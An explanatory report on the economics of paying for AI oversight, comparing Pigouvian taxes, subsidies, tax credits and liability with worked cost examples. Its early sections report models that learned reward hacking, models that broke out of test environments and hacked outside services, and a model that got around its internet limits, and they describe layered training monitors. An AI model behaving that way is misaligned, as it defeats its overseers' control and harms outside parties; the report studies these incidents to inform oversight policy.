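# Subsidies, government contracts, liability and insurance as incentives for costly AI oversight

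## What oversight costs a developer and why too little is bought

Oversight of an AI model means checking and correcting its behaviour while a company trains and tests it. People do some of this work and other AI models do the rest. For developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, oversight requires computing power, expert labour and time, and sometimes makes the product less useful. Much of the benefit goes to people who are neither the developers' customers nor their shareholders. A government can order developers to do the work. It can also try to make it financially worthwhile through tax credits, subsidised computing power, conditions in government contracts, liability rules, legal protection for careful developers and insurance. How large such an incentive has to be depends on what oversight costs and how much of it developers would do without the incentive.

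### What the work consists of

Much of the oversight that developers described in 2026 concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks by trial and error and earns a reward for success. Each task sits in an "environment", which is software with a goal and a way of scoring the result. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that learns to do this can also misbehave in other settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company, which makes the Claude models, deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with such flaws. In later cybersecurity simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the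 same degree in the same simulations.

Someone therefore has to vet the environments before a run, watch the model during it, judge the alarms and repair what went wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such system. Cheap detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, which OpenAI expects to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

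### What each part costs

Researchers use "safety tax" or "alignment tax" to mean the money, time or performance a developer gives up by building the safer version of a system. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes: with no tax, a developer has no reason to release the unsafe version, and at the maximum tax, the safe version is useless. The alignment researcher Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax into lost performance, development expenses (researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback) and time to deployment.

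Of the costs of oversight, computing power has the best figures. OpenAI estimates that its monitors add roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference they watch, where inference means running a model rather than updating it. The overhead varies substantially between workloads, and the percentage applies only to the monitored part, not to a whole training run. OpenAI has said that it will not bill customers for the overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

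Overheads of this size can fall quickly. Anthropic's filters on its released models are a different kind of safeguard from training oversight, but their cost history is unusually well documented. The first version added 23.7% to computing costs, and its successor adds about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the old overhead had limited how widely the company could use the filters. Much of the saving came from screening everything with a detector that needs very little computing and sending only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. OpenAI's training monitors already have this layered design, so their 20% overhead may not fall as far.

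Investigating a failure takes computing power too. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Outside experts estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation cost $4 million to $15 million, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not give a total cost for its response.

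The cost of expert labour is harder to estimate. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a writer who found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. She joined several hundred people who invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. A financial analysis can't be tested by running it, as computer code can, and AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write standards of this kind.

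Advertised pay for AI trainers gives some idea of what oversight costs. The median was $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026, with typical pay between $35 and $150, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a range of $24 to $300 across platforms for work in law, medicine and finance. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The developer pays the platform's margin on top of these wages. Much of the work also makes models more capable, and there seems to be no public figure for the share that counts as oversight.

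Oversight also takes up the time of a developer's own staff. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers into safeguards work, and paused most new product features. Most of that effort was security hardening, which is broader than oversight, and the company did not say how much it cost. The same account suggests that money alone would not have been enough. Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, every flagged environment needed a human decision, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

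Oversight can delay training, and the cost of a delay is hard to estimate even when the delay itself is well documented. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems, and in the summer it paused riskier environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that the summer pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*), so the cost of installing oversight includes the cost of that delay.

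OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold. It paused again in September after a research model got around the limits on its internet access, and abandoned the training run involved for a new one with more alignment work, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI then postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a company statement quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Training resumed in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

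Neither company has published an estimate of what a lost week costs. A month-long freeze on changes to environments also does not necessarily delay a release by a month.

There is hardly any evidence from frontier models on how much performance is lost to oversight. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied monitorability, or how easily an observer can follow a model's written reasoning, in small models. It found that monitorability was only weakly linked to ability and that the link varied by task. One small model became highly monitorable after training on instruction-following and lost substantial performance, but a single case is a poor basis for predicting how a frontier system would fare. A more practical measure is how often Anthropic's filters block harmless requests, which fell from 0.38% to 0.05% between the two versions.

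### Why developers buy too little

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Hugging Face had no say in how closely OpenAI watched its models in July 2026, but it suffered the break-in. When a developer weighs the price of better monitoring against the harm it would prevent, it counts harm to outsiders only to the extent that it will have to pay for that harm or cares about it. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) describes this as a market failure in which AI companies capture the rewards of powerful systems while society carries the gravest risks. It estimates that spending on capability is tens to hundreds of times spending on safety. That ratio suggests developers spend too little on safety but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows what the right ratio would be. Spending on oversight is too low if another dollar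 of it would prevent more than a dollar of harm.

Good intentions help less than one might expect, because a developer that slows down loses business to its rivals. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* points out that before anything has gone wrong, the danger of losing to a faster competitor is more vivid than the danger the precautions address. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's explanation that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, but it has some theoretical support. In the model that *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises, competitors divide their spending between safety, which lowers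 the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps win the race. Safety tends to be highest when one competitor is far ahead and lower when they are evenly matched. It can be especially low when the leader has only a small advantage, because the laggard may then give up safety to catch up.

The commercial pressure was visible in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had just insisted that it had no need to slow down when OpenAI announced its August pause. Axios' *AI+* (2026) observed that the two companies might end up on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. Anthropic then disclosed its own pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes both companies as trying to look careful without slowing so much that they lose customers.

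Knowledge about safety also spreads to competitors. OpenAI's disclosure of its July incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three incidents. Anthropic later used details OpenAI had published to build some of its test simulations. Both companies have published the designs of their monitors or filters, which any rival can copy. This benefits the public, but the company that paid for the work gets only part of its value and so has reason to do less of it. There appears to be no published estimate of the size of these spillovers.

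Developers buy some oversight without being told to. They bought a good deal in 2026, but much of it came late. Before July, OpenAI monitored the workloads it considered riskiest but not all training and testing that involved tools, and Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. Both widened their coverage after incidents embarrassed them. Either weak incentives or ignorance of the danger would explain the delay, and it is difficult to tell which from outside. Stronger evidence of weak incentives is that over 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. A company has little reason to ask for that unless it wants more caution than it can manage alone.

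### A worked example

A numerical case shows how large the gap can be. All its figures are invented.

A hypothetical developer is about to train a new model. Thorough oversight would cost it $150 million: $60 million for computing power, $40 million for experts and $50 million in profit lost to delay. Oversight would lower the chance of the model causing a disaster that does $100 billion of harm to other people from 1.0% to 0.6%. The developer would owe damages for any disaster, whether or not it was at fault, but could pay at most $20 billion. This example leaves out lost performance and damage to the developer's reputation.

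| Expected amounts, in $ million | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of oversight | 0 | 150 |
| Damages the developer pays | 200 | 120 |
| **Developer's total** | **200** | **270** |
| Harm to other people | 1,000 | 600 |
| **Society's total (oversight plus harm)** | **1,000** | **750** |

The oversight costs $150 million and reduces society's expected harm by $400 million (0.4% of $100 billion). The developer pays the full cost but saves only $80 million (0.4% of $20 billion), so it is $70 million better off without the oversight. An incentive has to cover that shortfall.

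The cost figures are at least plausible in scale. A 20% monitoring overhead on $300 million worth of computing would come to $60 million, and $40 million buys 800,000 hours of labour at $50 an hour, or 100,000 at $400, before any platform fees. The fall in risk from 1.0% to 0.6% can't be checked in the same way, because nobody can yet measure how much a given amount of oversight lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

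The rule for what the developer will do follows from comparing its two totals. Write *C* for the cost of oversight, *L* for the most the developer would pay after a disaster, *p₀* and *p₁* for the chance of disaster without and with oversight, and *P* for any payment it receives only if it does the work. Without oversight it expects to lose *p₀L*. With oversight it expects to lose *C* − *P* + *p₁L*. The second sum is no larger than the first when

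(*p₀* − *p₁*)*L* + *P* ≥ *C*.

A developer adopts oversight when its own saving plus the payment at least equals the cost. Here that means 80 + *P* ≥ 150, so the payment must be at least $70 million. The payment can also be profit from a contract that the developer could not otherwise win, or a saving on insurance. Money that the developer would receive whether or not it adopts oversight does not count, because it appears on both sides of the comparison.

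At this price, oversight is worth buying for society if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.15 percentage points, but the developer will not buy it unprompted until the reduction reaches 0.75 points. A developer able to pay the full $100 billion in damages would save $400 million by buying oversight and need no prompting, so the whole shortfall in this example comes from the developer's limited ability to pay. Pressure from rivals and leaking knowledge would add to the shortfall to the extent that the $50 million for delay understates them.

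### Incentives and mandates

A mandate would close the gap by requiring the oversight and punishing a developer that skipped it. An incentive leaves the choice with the developer and changes what each option is worth, so a developer with unusually high costs may still lawfully decline. One kind of incentive, the Pigouvian tax, charges the developer for the risk it creates. The others work in different ways:

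- Tax credits, grants and prizes cover part of the cost of oversight with public money.
- Public computing power gives developers and researchers free or cheap machine time for safety work.
- Contract conditions let a government, as a customer, buy only from developers that can show evidence of good oversight.
- Liability rules make a developer pay for the harm its models do, so that preventing harm saves it money.
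- A safe harbour reduces or removes that liability for developers that meet a stated standard.
- Insurance turns the risk into a yearly premium, which an insurer can lower for a developer with better oversight.

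## Taxing risk or paying for oversight

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that governments could use taxes to correct what economists now call externalities. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that an activity does to others. Factory smoke was one of Pigou's examples. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) apply the argument to AI and count catastrophic risk from frontier models among the harms that developers ignore in their decisions. A subsidy for oversight can give a developer the same reason to be careful as a tax on risk, but the two have very different effects on profits, public money and the number of developers.

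### Setting the charge

Suppose a company earns *π*(*x*) from *x* units of an activity that does *E*(*x*) of harm to outsiders. Left alone, it expands until another unit adds nothing to its profit. Society would want it to stop earlier, at the level *s* where another unit adds as much harm as profit. A tax of *t* per unit makes the company stop there if

*t* = *E*′(*s*).

The right-hand side is the marginal external harm: the extra harm to outsiders from one more unit at that level.

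When the harm is a possible disaster, the charge has to equal the expected harm that the developer would not pay for itself. Write *H* for the harm a disaster would do, *L* for the most the developer would pay in damages and *p* for the chance of disaster. The tax is then

*T* = *p*(*H* − *L*).

In the worked example, a disaster would leave outsiders with $80 billion of uncompensated harm. The tax is 1.0% of that sum ($800 million) without oversight and 0.6% ($480 million) with it, so adopting oversight saves a developer $320 million. A government could instead pay a developer $320 million to adopt it.

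| Developer's expected cost, in $ million | No policy | Tax | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without oversight | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| With oversight | 270 | 750 | −50 |
| **Gain from adopting oversight** | **−70** | **250** | **250** |

Under the tax, the developer's costs equal society's total costs, which are $1,000 million without oversight and $750 million with it, so the developer makes the choice that society would. The subsidy gives the developer the same $250 million gain from adopting oversight.

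Both policies give this developer a larger incentive than it needs, since $70 million would be enough. The reason to use the full $320 million is that a government rarely knows what oversight costs each developer. A $70 million payment is enough for developers whose costs are at most $150 million, while a $320 million payment is enough for those whose costs are at most $400 million, the value of the harm that oversight prevents. A developer with costs of $200 million would turn down the smaller payment, even though its oversight would be worth twice what it cost. The government still has to estimate the harm, but it doesn't need to know the costs, because each developer knows its own.

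### Profits, entry and public money

The developer's profits are $800 million higher under the subsidy than under the tax, whether or not it adopts oversight. The subsidy is therefore equivalent to the tax plus an unconditional payment of $800 million. This payment does not change an existing developer's decision about oversight, but it does change how many companies find it worthwhile to become developers.

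Suppose a newcomer's model would bring in $500 million before the costs in the table, and that this is also everything the model is worth to society. Even with oversight, the model would cost society $750 million, so society is better off without it. Under the tax, the newcomer would lose $250 million by entering, so it stays out. Under the subsidy, it would make $550 million by entering, and even a company whose model earned nothing would gain $50 million. The subsidy makes each developer safer but can still raise the total risk by attracting new ones, because two careful developers at 0.6% each create more risk together than one careless developer at 1.0%.

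A smaller subsidy avoids much of this. If the government pays only the $70 million shortfall, a careful developer's costs are $200 million, the same as a careless developer's costs with no policy, so the subsidy gives newcomers no new reason to enter. There would still be too many developers, because other people would still bear most of the risk each one creates.

The subsidy also pays for improvement from a starting point, so a developer gains by looking riskier at the outset than it is, whereas under the tax it gains by looking safer. Both policies therefore need someone to check how risky the developer is.

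In the worked example, the treasury would collect $480 million from each careful developer if it taxed risk, and pay each one $320 million if it paid for oversight. Faivre and Cen consider the revenue itself a reason to tax AI, because public oversight bodies have small budgets. They report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received at most $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. One careful developer's tax would be at least 48 times that amount. The money would go to oversight only if the law reserved it for that purpose.

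### Prices and quantities

A tax or subsidy sets a price and lets the developer decide how much oversight to buy. A government can instead set a minimum amount of oversight or a maximum amount of risky activity, and let the cost vary. If the government knew everyone's costs, it could get the same result either way. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 how the two approaches differ when the government does not know these costs.

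Suppose each extra unit of oversight costs more than the last, with the marginal cost rising by *c* per unit, and prevents less harm than the last, with the marginal benefit falling by *b* per unit. Now let costs turn out higher than the government expected. The ideal response is to buy somewhat less oversight. Under a fixed price the developer cuts back too far, and under a fixed quantity it does not cut back at all. The mistake under the price is *b*/*c* times as large as the mistake under the quantity. On average, the price beats the quantity by

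*σ*²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²,

where *σ*² is the variance of the government's error about costs. The price is better when *c* is larger than *b*, and the quantity is better when *b* is larger. If *b* is four times *c*, the mistake under the price is four times as large and does sixteen times as much damage, because the damage grows with the square of the mistake. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same result from the cost side: when marginal costs are fairly flat, a small error in the price leads to a large error in the quantity.

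This favours firm limits for catastrophic risk only if the marginal harm curve is steep, and a disaster can be enormous without making the curve steep. If each of ten training runs adds a 0.1% chance of the same disaster, the marginal harm is high but nearly flat, and a tax works well. The curve is steep if there is a threshold, for example if a model could evade monitoring entirely once coverage fell below some level. A tax set slightly too low could then be disastrous, and a minimum level of oversight would be much safer. Nobody has measured this curve for AI.

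A government can also use both instruments. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that when a regulator does not know how a company will learn about a new technology's risks, the rule that does best in the worst case is a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experimentation. Tradable permits are another way to fix a quantity. The government caps the total, and companies buy and sell shares of it. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose permits for the computing that companies use to run AI models, although their aims are efficiency and lower emissions.

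### What to tax or reward

Tax authorities cannot directly observe a developer's real chance of causing a disaster, so a practical scheme has to tax or reward a proxy for it. Faivre and Cen argue that a corrective tax should fall on something that tax authorities can verify from records, that closely tracks the harm and that the taxpayer can reduce. Each available measure fails at least one of these tests.

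**Computing used** is comparatively easy to count, but a tax on it charges careful and careless developers alike and makes oversight more expensive. Oversight uses $60 million of computing in the worked example, so a 10% tax would raise the shortfall from $70 million to $76 million. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a race model in which more expensive computing can make evenly matched competitors less careful, unless the difficulty of achieving safety rises fast enough as performance improves. A computing tax might still be useful for discouraging very large training runs or for raising money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

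**Spending on oversight** is recorded, and tax credits for research are usually based on recorded spending. But this rewards expense rather than protection. A subsidy proportional to the computing overhead of Anthropic's filters would have shrunk by about 96% when the company made them more efficient. It is also hard to check which spending counts as safety work. Gan points out that safety research is difficult to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, and that the same work can do both. In Gan's simulations, a government loses little by fixing safety's share of computing in advance, unless safety work also advances capability.

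An auditor can check whether a developer is **following a method**, such as monitoring every training run. But a developer paid to use one method has little reason to look for a better one. The method can also be in place but work poorly. For instance, an inspector counting Anthropic's reviewers would not have noticed that the reviewers had dismissed correct warnings.

**Test results** come closer to what the public cares about, and they let the developer find the cheapest way to do well. But they are only as good as the tests, and a developer that knows the questions can tune its model to them. This is the same failure as reward hacking, except that the company is exploiting the measure instead of the model.

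**Harm done** is the most accurate measure, but it is available last. A charge on it also stops working once the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Bornstein and Bedi suggest a deposit that a developer gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. The deposit makes the money easier to collect, but a $5 billion deposit from the developer in the worked example would come out of the $20 billion it could already lose. A yearly charge on expected harm avoids this problem because the developer can easily pay the $800 million charge, but someone has to estimate the chance of disaster.

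### Effort that nobody measures

Most of these measures capture only part of what good oversight involves. In their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employer paying a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Paying more for the measured task increases the worker's effort on it. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, it also reduces effort on the rest.

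Applied to oversight, let *B₁* be the value to the public of one more hour of measured work and *B₂* the value of one more hour of unmeasured work. Let *k* be the hours of unmeasured work that a developer drops for each extra hour of measured work. Leaving aside errors in the measurement, the best payment for an hour of measured work is

*B₁* − *kB₂*.

Suppose an hour of running standard safety tests is worth $200 to the public, and an hour of searching for unknown faults is worth $300. If each extra hour of testing displaces half an hour of searching, the government should pay $50 for it rather than $200. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the net benefit is minus $40, and the government should pay nothing.

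The size of *k* depends largely on whether developers can hire more people. When few people can do a job, most of the extra hours spent on a rewarded task have to come from other work. Anthropic's backlog of unvetted training environments in spring 2026 suggests that *k* can be high in the short run. Over a longer period, money can attract more people, and *k* should fall.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest weakening rewards for the measured task, or giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A government could follow the second suggestion by rewarding developers for test results while giving outside researchers a fixed budget to look for faults that the tests miss.

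### Economic models of AI regulation

Several economists have built models in which the technology's dangers are themselves uncertain. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, many industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to go back. Companies adopt too early because they count only their private share of the damage. The tax that corrects this is

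*τ* = *μλη*(*δ* − *γ*)*Q* / (*ρ* − *g*).

Here *μ* is the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. *Q* is the quality of the technology, and *δ* and *γ* are the social and private damage per unit of *Q*. Dividing by *ρ* − *g*, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, adds up the damage over all future years. The formula is again Pigou's charge, an estimate of the expected harm the company leaves to others.

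The tax is very sensitive to its inputs. The paper's illustrative values are 20% for *μ*, 5% for *λ*, one half for *η* and 4% for *ρ*. With these values, an industry whose social damage would be four times its output and whose private damage would be twice its output faces a tax of 71% of output if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and 500% if it grows by 3.8%. Both growth rates come from the paper. Officials whose growth estimates differed by about one percentage point would therefore set taxes that differed by a factor of seven.

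Charging every industry the same rate takes less work than setting separate rates, but Acemoglu and Lensman find that it generally falls short of the best outcome. A single rate cannot change the order in which industries adopt the technology. Industries that would bear the least damage themselves still adopt first, even if they do the most harm to others. A social media platform, for instance, could profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. The model supports keeping the most dangerous uses off the market until the technology has a record of safety. It covers companies that use AI, not those that train it, so it applies to oversight only by analogy.

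Guerreiro and colleagues study a different problem, disagreement between developers and governments about the danger. In their model, a developer can test a product on a limited number of users before releasing it widely. If everyone agrees about the risks, a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs leads to the right decisions. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too soon. In the worked example, a developer that thought the official risk estimates were ten times too high would expect oversight to save it only $40 million, even if it had to pay for the whole $100 billion disaster, so it would not spend $150 million on oversight.

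A tax that the government collects in advance, based on its own estimate, works better here. The optimist's bill falls by $320 million if it adopts oversight, whatever it believes. But Guerreiro and colleagues show that the ideal advance tax also depends on the developer's private beliefs, partly because those beliefs determine how much testing it does. Developers would therefore pretend to be pessimists to lower their tax. In their model, the government solves this by requiring tests on a limited scale, then approving or refusing wider release. This also works when developers cannot pay for all the harm they do.

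The model's result depends heavily on judging every outcome by society's beliefs about the risk, which the regulator shares, and on assuming that developers are never more pessimistic. If the regulator, rather than the developers, is wrong about the risk, compulsory approval forces developers to follow the regulator's mistaken judgment.

Another group of models supports rewards. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) model developers racing for a large prize. A developer that skips precautions moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out its gains. Precautions are better for the group when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Without incentives, developers take them only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), because a developer that skips precautions takes the whole prize when racing one that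 doesn't. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers skip them when the risk is between 33% and 78%, even though taking them would be better for the group. Below 33%, skipping precautions is better for everyone in the model.

Strong punishment reduced careless development in both the middle range and the low range, where caution is a loss in the model. Rewards did not have this side effect. Jensen and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that taxes, unlike subsidies, can over-regulate. That goes a little further than the model, in which the punishments and rewards come from competitors, who give up some of their own speed to slow each other down or help each other along. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that punishment may be more effective when the risk is clearly high.

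This finding is not a reliable guide to catastrophic risk, for two reasons. First, the disaster in the model destroys only the careless developer's own winnings. If outsiders suffered too, the range in which speed is good for everyone would be narrower. Second, the model leaves out public money. In the worked example, a government that paid $600 million for oversight would persuade developers to spend up to $680 million preventing $400 million of harm, which is also over-regulation, though the taxpayer bears the cost.

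A companion paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), models a way to punish without over-regulating. Developers choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely, and only those that break it are sanctioned. This gave good results in every short race modelled. A real developer might decline to promise, so such a scheme would probably need to offer developers something in return for promising.

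### Foreign competition and the choice of instrument

The main practical objection to a tax is that developers can leave. Jensen and colleagues note that governments may regulate too little because they want their own companies to beat foreign rivals. Suppose the developer in the worked example could spend $300 million to move to a country without the tax. Its expected cost there, without oversight, would be $500 million, compared with $750 million if it stayed and was careful. It would leave, and the tax would produce neither revenue nor oversight. Since a disaster could cross borders, the people the tax was meant to protect might be no safer.

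The government could keep the developer from leaving by lowering both tax bills equally. If it charged $500 million without oversight and $180 million with it, the careful developer's costs at home would be $450 million, which is less than the cost of leaving. Oversight would still reduce its tax bill by $320 million. Bornstein and Bedi explain that carbon markets in the European Union, China, California and South Korea similarly give away many emission permits to discourage companies from moving to places with laxer rules. A company that emits less can still sell its spare permits, so it still has a reason to cut emissions. The drawback is that the industry stays larger than it would under the full charge.

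Governments can also tax sales to their residents instead of activity within their borders. Faivre and Cen observe that many countries already collect consumption taxes on digital services from the seller. Developers could not avoid such a tax by moving a data centre, but it would affect their oversight only if the rate depended on that oversight, which brings back the problem of measuring it.

Subsidies give developers a reason to stay, and companies are less likely to lobby against them. They suit a government that wants oversight soon and has little idea how large the risk is. They also cost public money and can enlarge an industry whose products are dangerous, so the case for them is strongest when the payment is close to the shortfall and there are few developers. Over a longer period, the case for a tax is stronger, because it continues to charge for the risk that remains after oversight.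 A tax requires a credible estimate of that risk and some way to stop developers from escaping the tax. On present evidence, the estimate is the harder requirement to meet. Faivre and Cen themselves describe the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe as inherently speculative.

Faivre and Cen list American tax measures that have other aims. Virginia has approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time levy on large AI companies' stock to start a public wealth fund. Neither would charge a careful developer less than a careless one. Faivre and Cen see one political advantage in using the tax system, because major fiscal bills can pass the US Senate by a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation. Tax credits for oversight could pass the same way.

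## Tax credits, grants and prizes for oversight work

A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on a specified activity. The United States has had one for research since 1981. Proposals for a similar credit for AI safety have made little progress. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether the US or the UK will enact a tax incentive for independent security audits of AI models before 2029, and notes that no such bill has moved past the proposal stage.

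### The credit, the buyers' incentive and the clawback

*Racing to Safety* seems to contain the most detailed plan. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a credit for safety research, a tax break for buyers of secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. They chose the tax code partly because American politicians who want to win an AI race with China are reluctant to restrict American companies but might agree to reward them.

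Companies could claim the credit for verifiable spending on safety research. According to a review by the tax scholar Narotzki, the qualifying expenses in an earlier draft included staff training in secure design, research on making models behave as intended, tests of resistance to attack, and work on explaining models' decisions. The draft started with broad categories, to be narrowed as the field matured. Tax officials would have to judge the claims and, according to the draft, may lack the expertise.

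The model for the proposed AI credit is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, after which companies developed hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, as Arbel (2026) points out in *Catalytic Regulation*, and the drug credit changed where they spent it. But the 1983 law did more than the AI proposal would. Its credit originally covered half the cost of clinical trials, and each approved drug also got seven years of exclusive sales for the disease it treated. Regulators could also tell whether a drug worked.

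The buyers' incentive would make certified AI products cheaper. Arbel's example is a 10% credit on what a customer pays for an AI service. Foreign developers would have to meet the same standards to benefit, much as foreign appliance makers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits. But the subsidy would grow with a developer's sales, not its oversight costs. If the developer in the worked example could keep half of the credit's value by raising prices, $1.4 billion of certified sales would cover its $70 million shortfall and cost the treasury $140 million. If sales were $14 billion, the treasury would pay $1.4 billion for the same oversight.

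Taking a credit back after a disaster adds almost no deterrent. A careful developer with a $70 million credit would face a 0.6% chance of losing it, an expected cost of $420,000, and would probably have no money left to repay it after $20 billion in damages. Taking credits back is more useful against false claims, but only with an added penalty. If auditors catch one false claim in five and the developer only has to repay the credit, falsely claiming $70 million still gains it $56 million on average. Removing that gain would require a $280 million penalty on top of repayment.

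The case for the plan relies on the estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on capability than on safety. Arbel's best example is OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but later gave the team only 1% to 2%. That left 49 to 99 times as much for everything else at the company, which fits the estimate. But this was only one team at one company, and the team was disbanded in 2024. "Everything else" also included serving customers and other safety work. For the workloads that OpenAI was monitoring in 2026, the 20% overhead implies a ratio of only five to one. The ratio depends on what counts as safety spending, and the size of any credit would too.

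### How high the rate would have to be

The developer in the worked example needs $70 million. If its $100 million of direct spending on computing and experts qualifies, a 70% credit would provide that amount. If the $50 million in profit lost to delay also qualified, a credit of about 47% would be enough, but tax law does not normally treat forgone profit as an expense. The US research credit covers employees' wages, supplies, some contract research and computer rental, according to Tax Notes Federal (2026).

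Other rules of that credit could reduce the claim further. Generally, only 65% of spending on contract research counts. According to Compute Law Blog, rented computers count only if someone else owns and operates them away from the developer's premises and the developer is not their main user. A developer that trains in its own data centres, or rents a whole one, might be unable to claim any of the $60 million it spends on computing.

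| What qualifies | Qualifying cost, $ million | Rate needed to cover $70 million | Value of a 25% credit, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, experts and delay | 150 | 47% | 37.5 |
| Computing and experts | 100 | 70% | 25 |
| Computing, and outside experts at 65% | 86 | 81% | 21.5 |
| Employed experts only | 40 | 175% | 10 |

The existing credit pays 20% of spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simplified formula. According to Compute Law Blog, the work must involve experiments to resolve a technical uncertainty, and routine data collection is excluded. Designing a new monitor would probably qualify, but using a proven one on every training run might not, and a developer has to do both. A credit for safety research could therefore leave much of the cost of oversight uncovered.

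*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a rival ten-year tax credit of 25%. It would cover eight areas of work, from alignment and security to data privacy and fairness. Developers would have to publish their findings and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of more powerful models. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme and could consult technical agencies. Axios (2025) reported that the group lobbied Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package.

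This credit would be worth $25 million on $100 million of spending, which leaves the developer $45 million short. The credit might be worth much less. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the scheme with a company that spends $40 million and may exempt $10 million of income from tax. At the 21% US corporate rate, that exemption saves $2.1 million, about 5% of the spending. Haykel also suggests making the credit refundable or tradable for developers that operate at a loss, since a company that owes no tax can't use an ordinary credit.

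### Work that would have happened anyway

Additionality is the share of subsidised work that nobody would have done without the subsidy. Suppose ten developers like the one in the example could claim $70 million each, and six would have adopted oversight anyway to protect their reputations. The treasury would spend $700 million to persuade four developers, or $175 million each. Since oversight spares outsiders $320 million of uncompensated harm per developer, the public would still gain. It would lose if fewer than about 22% of the payments changed a developer's decision.

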